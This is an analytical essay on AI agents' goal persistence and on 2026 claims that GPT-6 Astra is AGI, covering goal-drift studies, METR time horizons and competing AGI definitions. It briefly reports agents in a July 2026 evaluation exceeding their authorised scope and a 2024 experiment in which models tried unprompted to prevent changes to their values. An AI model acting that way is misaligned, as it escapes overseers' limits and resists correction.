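The results are also a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had to leave out thinking models because they often made up the software's replies instead of waiting for them.

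### Drifting away from a goal

A model may start out pursuing the right goal and later switch to another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. The agent manages a portfolio over many quarters, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It receives emails and news stories that favour a competing goal, such as profit, but nobody tells it to change its goal. The drift score measures how much the share of its budget invested in stocks that serve its original goal falls under this pressure. If the share is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

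All four models drifted from their assigned goals. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift.

The agents did worse when they had to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, although it didn't always sell all the wrong ones.

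To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with equally long filler text. Most of the drift disappeared, so the agents hadn't simply lost track of a goal stated long before. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern appears in their earlier replies, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

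Newer models do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under similar pressure for 30 steps and found almost no drift. But many drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already gone wrong. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, and in the longest test of switching between goals, only GPT-5.1 did. Several other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

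Some of this apparent drift was misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the firm already held. Some models also kept to a goal for too long. When the researchers changed the assigned goal halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old one.

Drifting from an assigned goal isn't always a fault. In a second simulation, set in an emergency department, the agent's goal was to treat insured patients first, even if others were in worse condition. Most people would probably prefer an agent that drifted from that goal.

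### METR's time horizons

The investment simulations test whether an agent keeps to a goal, but the work is fairly simple. METR's time horizons cover harder tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps it up to date. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths, measured by how long the tasks take people. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The agent may take more or less time than a person would.

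*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find a model's upper limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

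METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

A long horizon is good evidence of persistence, since an agent that lost track of its goal could hardly finish a day's work. A short one is harder to interpret because the agent may just lack a necessary skill. The tasks also make it fairly easy to keep pursuing the goal. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic, citing METR's own acknowledgement that the original tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and rarely penalised mistakes.

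According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people at OpenAI had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict METR's figures, because the tasks were different and an intervention might be anything from a quick clarification to a rescue. But it does mean that a company can't leave an agent alone with 16 hours of ordinary work just because the agent has a 16-hour horizon on tests.

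Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He concludes that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real work. That seems right for messy projects, but the progress on well-defined tasks is still real.

### Working out what somebody wants

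Astra inferred the unstated goals of unfamiliar games, but each game had a single fixed goal. Lee points out that in real workplaces the goal may be unclear or change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To design a useful test, a model has to work out what the researchers want to learn, which they may not be able to spell out themselves. The models may also have lacked the technical judgement to design a good test, so their failure can't be attributed entirely to misunderstanding the goal.

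Goals usually come with unstated limits as well. Everitt and colleagues give the example that it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An employee whose manager asks for higher profits doesn't need to be told not to defraud customers.

OpenAI and METR reported that agents in a July 2026 evaluation went beyond their authorised scope. The agents may have understood the limits and ignored them, which would mean they pursued the goal too single-mindedly. Or they may have pursued it competently but wrongly inferred that the task allowed what they did. Their actions would fit either explanation. If researchers repeated the evaluation with clearer limits and the agents stayed within them, a misreading would be the more likely explanation.

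The agents showed initiative in both cases. Under a definition that considers only whether an agent pursues a goal, their behaviour would count in their favour, but the people who set the task would regard it as a serious failure.

### Goals from prompts and training

A sceptic could object that none of these goals belong to the agent, because a person writes the prompt, developers choose the training, and the agent merely carries out the goals they have given it.

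The usual reply is that human goals have outside causes too. Evolution made people want food and company, parents and teachers shaped their ambitions, and employers assign their work. If an outside cause disqualified a goal, people would have no goals of their own.

This reply answers the objection about where goals come from, but people and current agents still differ in what they do with their goals. A person can weigh one goal against another, give up a career, and take up a new ambition that lasts for decades. An agent whose goal is in its prompt will normally stop pursuing it once the prompt is gone. A better question is whether an agent has lasting goals that its prompt doesn't mention, and whether it can revise them.

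A little evidence suggests that models have such goals. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. Everitt and colleagues suspect a preference for short answers, which would be a more ordinary example. In both cases, training would have produced the goal, much as upbringing does in people, but neither case shows a model deciding to adopt a new one.

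Agents set smaller goals as steps towards a larger one, such as fetching a key to open a door. Absolute Zero even generated its own programming problems, but people wrote the formula that rewarded it for good ones.

It isn't clear that general intelligence requires more than this. Gubrud wanted machines that could replace people at work, and most employees work toward goals that someone else chose. Yamada's strong autonomy does require a machine to set and revise its own goals, but an assistant that did so freely might be less useful.

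### What current agents can do

Current agents can pursue an assigned goal, at least when the task is well defined and a computer can check the result. The tests that separated effort from ability used older models, so nobody knows how fully the newest agents use their abilities.

Current AI agents can only partly infer unstated goals. They do it well in small games but much less reliably in open-ended work, where they may also miss limits that a person would take for granted.

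Current AI agents have become much better at keeping to a goal. The best models resist pressure that misled earlier models and can complete tasks that take people many hours. But many models tested in early 2026 still copied the mistakes of an agent whose work they had taken over, and agents often need human help with long tasks in real workplaces.

There is no good evidence that current agents set their own goals, beyond choosing the steps towards a goal they already have. Training may leave them with some lasting preferences, but the experiments on goal pursuit and drift used only goals that researchers had assigned.

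## The September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later say that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips were used to train Astra, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

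Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points this out and quotes Brockman's most direct statement, from an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was vaguer at the press briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). That agreement once had a clause that AGI would trigger, but the companies have replaced the clause with a fixed term, so using the word has much smaller consequences for OpenAI than it once might have had. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim,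 as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term.

Huang has used the term AGI in different ways. In 2023, he meant software that could do reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, according to HotNews.ro's *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”*. In March 2026, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. R&D World reports that he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang had changed his definition again. Fortune (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare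 AGI. Huang obviously does, though this doesn't make him wrong.

### The AGI Society's list of tests

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. Because Brockman and Huang had not named a test, the Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades.

Some of these have little in common. The Lovelace Test asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. Steve Wozniak's coffee test asks whether a machine could make coffee in a random kitchen. Nils Nilsson's employment test asks whether it could do the jobs people are paid to do. The Society also included Turing's imitation game, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, METR's time horizons, and research on robots and driverless cars.

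Astra had been tested on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where its score depended heavily on the harness, and on several benchmarks of mathematics and computer work. The table gives some of the results OpenAI reported.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic professional tasks | 59.3% |
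| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating work with several steps | 41.4% |

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence may not apply to Astra, because a newer model isn't necessarily better at everything. GPT-4.5 passed for human more often than GPT-5 did, although the conditions differed. For other abilities on the list, the Society found no direct evaluation of Astra.

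Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* concluded that the published evidence did not yet support the claim that Astra was AGI. This leaves open whether Astra is AGI, since the absence of a test result doesn't show that it would fail. A model without a robot does seem unable to pass the coffee test, but that matters only if general intelligence requires physical skill, and many definitions don't require it.

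The Society also objected to giving Astra credit for other systems' work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The two models together might meet a criterion that neither meets alone, but Brockman and Huang's claims were only about Astra.

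OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The most obvious test would have been GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra. The results it did give are hard to use instead. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, for example, but without knowing how people would do on the same tasks, we can't tell whether it outperforms them.

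### Critics of the claim

Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". A post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus's first reaction, in which he called Astra impressive and felt vindicated because it seemed to build symbolic models of the world, as he had long said AI should. But according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he thought it still fell short of the usual definitions of AGI, because progress in areas such as programming doesn't establish general ability.

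Marcus prefers a list of ten very different tasks he drew up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

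*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the technology consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped to write a definition that compares AI with an educated adult, and several of the ten tasks are beyond nearly every educated adult. The objection is fair if he meant that a system must do eight of them to be AGI. But he and Brundage proposed eight as strong evidence, which makes the list closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one. On that reading, Astra could still be AGI even though it can do only one or two of the tasks.

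Forrester considers Astra an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester also admits that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, its collaboration is unreliable, and it needs close supervision. So Astra meets two of Forrester's three criteria only in part. Voss's definition requires new learning to build on old, so losing what was learned after each session would be a serious failure.

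Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applied a much stricter standard. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure refutes the claim that Astra is AGI only if AGI requires every human ability.

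Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, smarter at what, and with which tools. She objected that economic value depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so it is a strange threshold for intelligence. A nurse's work does not require less intelligence when her pay falls. Johnson doesn't think Astra has reached AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition also makes it hard to be confident that Astra has not reached AGI.

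### Researchers who think AGI came earlier

Some researchers think AGI arrived earlier than Brockman claims. A comment in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra, argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces some of its evidence: judges had taken GPT-4.5 for a person 73 per cent of the time, readers had preferred some machine-written literary texts to ones by human experts, and models had achieved high-level results in mathematics, science and programming.

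The comment's case depends on the breadth of the results. A sceptic could attribute any one of them to narrow training, but it is harder to explain all of them that way. There is much less evidence in the comment about whether the model can retain what it learns or keep to a goal for weeks. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires those abilities could accept every result and still reject the conclusion.

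The comment acknowledges that most of the field disagreed. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of leading researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is a poor guide to Astra, though, because it took place 18 months earlier and asked about a method of reaching AGI that developers may since have changed.

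In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities. To predict the next word in a physics textbook, for example, it helps to know some physics. People, by contrast, can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning aren't so cleanly separated in language models.

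Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also finds it lacks a creative spark. By Gubrud's definition, doing a skilled person's work faster would be a large part of what AGI requires, but Goertzel is looking for creativity, which speed doesn't provide.

### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

A definition can combine many abilities instead of relying on any one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper has more than thirty authors, including Marcus.

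To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time have drawn on this theory since around 2000. The researchers adapted tests of this kind for AI and scored ten broad abilities.

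| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Acquired knowledge | General knowledge; reading and writing; mathematics |
| Central executive | Reasoning about new problems; working memory; storing long-term memories; retrieving long-term memories |
| Perception | Vision; hearing |
| Output | Speed |

Each ability is worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored close to zero for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and still knowing it later. Nearly all the progress between the two models was therefore in other abilities. If both scored exactly zero for memory storage, GPT-4 earned 30 per cent of the remaining points and GPT-5 earned about 63 per cent.

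One would expect a zero from a model with frozen weights, though a harness that saved notes might raise the score. The scores are almost a year older than Astra, so they can't show how Astra would do.

The method has an advantage over tests such as ARC-AGI-3 because a developer can't get a high total by concentrating on one kind of problem. It also shows where a system is weak. But its tests are designed for people, in whom abilities tend to go together. A person who knows many facts has had to learn them, so good general knowledge is some evidence that a person can remember new things, whereas GPT-5 has the knowledge without that ability.

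### When an average and a minimum disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but an average can still hide a severe weakness. Suppose system A matches an educated adult on nine of the ten abilities but can't store new memories, while system B reaches 80 per cent of the adult's level on all ten. An examiner who requires an average of at least 85 per cent would call A AGI but not B, and one who requires at least 75 per cent on every ability would reach the opposite verdict.

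| | Memory storage | Each of the other nine | Average | Average of at least 85% | At least 75% on every ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% | 100% | 90% | Pass | Fail |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 80% | Fail | Pass |

The examiners disagree about both systems even though they agree on every score. The verdicts also depend on the weights. If memory storage counted double, A's average would be 900 ÷ 11, or about 82 per cent, and A would fail the first examiner's rule too.

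For someone who wants machines to replace people at work, B may be the better candidate. A would do excellent work but would have to relearn things such as its colleagues' names every day. Under the minimum rule, however, a blind person would lack general intelligence because she would score zero for vision, which is absurd. Perception could be exempted from the rule, but someone would then have to decide which abilities general intelligence does not require.

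The two rules agree if the pass mark is 100 per cent, because a system can average 100 per cent only with full marks for everything. A strict reading of "match or exceed" therefore avoids the dispute, but the dispute returns when people treat a total as a measure of progress. The abilities GPT-5 lacks may be much harder to build than the ones it has, so its score of 57 per cent doesn't mean developers have done 57 per cent of the work of building AGI.

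### DeepMind's levels and cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, published in 2023, rate how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can handle. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The higher levels are "Expert", "Virtuoso" and then "Superhuman".

Because the rule uses the word "most", a single weakness doesn't necessarily disqualify a system. System A could count as competent despite having no lasting memory if each cognitive task used only one of the ten abilities and the tasks were spread evenly among them. In practice, many tasks need both memory and reasoning, so System A would fail at more than a tenth of all tasks.

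Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the competent level is the one that fits most earlier ideas of AGI. Forrester now places Astra at roughly that level. Confirming this would require comparing Astra with skilled adults on a large, representative set of tasks. The AGI Society's review found only parts of such a comparison.

DeepMind's scale also separates autonomy from ability, although DeepMind considers how the two are related. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. A system that does excellent work but needs a person to approve every step could therefore be competent AGI on DeepMind's scale without meeting OpenAI's definition.

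In March 2026, DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg proposed a more detailed method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It draws on decades of psychological research, as Fortune explains, and divides cognition into ten dimensions, according to Huxiu. It produces a cognitive profile, which is more informative than a single number. But to decide from a profile whether a system is AGI, somebody still has to choose a criterion, such as the average score, the lowest score or most of the scores.

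### One claim under five kinds of definition

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones tested how much the verdict on whether AI systems are AGI depends on the kind of definition. He took a simplified version of a common claim, that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it by five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

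| What the definition measures | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position in a classification of capabilities | No |
| A profile of abilities, as in human intelligence tests | No |
| Efficiency at acquiring new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided, for lack of evidence about replaced work |

He also considered the view that AGI is too empty a term to support any verdict, which refuses to answer yes or no.

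The claim sounds stronger than it is because it compares the model with a well-educated adult, the same standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Their definition requires a system to match that adult across ten abilities, whereas the claim requires it to do better only on "many" tasks. A system with no lasting memory can easily satisfy the claim and still fall well short of their definition.

The result for skill acquisition is now out of date. It relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 problems, long before Astra's scores on the games. Anyone repeating the exercise would have to judge that row again in light of those scores, though the answer might still be "no", since ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra AGI. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he says other people need to try the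 method before it can be considered validated.

The second part of his framework covers who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, and who may change it. He compares a definition written by an interested party to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The standard might be good, but the public has reason to want somebody else to check it. Huang's claim is worse, because he gave no standard to check.

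Aguilera Briones expects people to keep disagreeing about AGI however capable the systems become, because their definitions reflect different ideas of what is worth measuring. This is a good reply to the argument in Huxiu that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived. Two people with different definitions could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

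### Replacing AGI with adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would rather drop the term AGI. They argue that even people aren't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as moving around and planning, and they are poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but on this view he seems good only because other people are worse, since ordinary computers beat him easily.

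Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but the word "general" still has meaning. People call a doctor a general practitioner because she treats a wider range of illnesses than a heart surgeon, not because they think she can treat everything.

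Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to outperform humans at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't. The main measure is how quickly a system learns new tasks. They prefer this to a list of required tasks, because the list would keep growing. This measure would also let developers build specialised systems instead of one that does everything. Marcus has made a similar suggestion, R&D World reports. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a specialised system that predicts the structure of molecules.

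Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They fault OpenAI's charter because it covers only economically valuable work and because nobody could test a system on an ever-growing list of jobs. But their own definition has similar difficulties. Somebody must decide what is "important", as with what is economically valuable. It is also hard to compare the learning speed of a system that knows nothing about a task with that of one that has read a thousand books on it, a problem Chollet's formula tries to solve.

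Their disagreement with Chollet is mostly about the word "general", since he also measures how efficiently a system learns. Changing the name would remove one source of confusion, but most of the work of designing a test would remain. The new name would also make Astra's status clearer, because there is no good case for calling it a Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Astra learned small games quickly, but nobody has shown that it can learn to exceed people at anything important.

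### Newer models

Two candidates newer than Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 in November. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a personal list of milestones on the way to superintelligence, records that one engineer used Fable 5.2 to coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The same entry gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with Astra's 57.2 per cent, though the tools may have differed.

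These are better results on the kinds of task that models already did well, and they don't settle whether a system without lasting memory can be AGI. Anthropic also said it had deliberately limited the abilities that do most to speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5. A low score for one of those abilities would partly reflect that decision. Under a rule that requires every ability, such a decision could keep a model from counting as AGI even if the developer knew how to build one that would.
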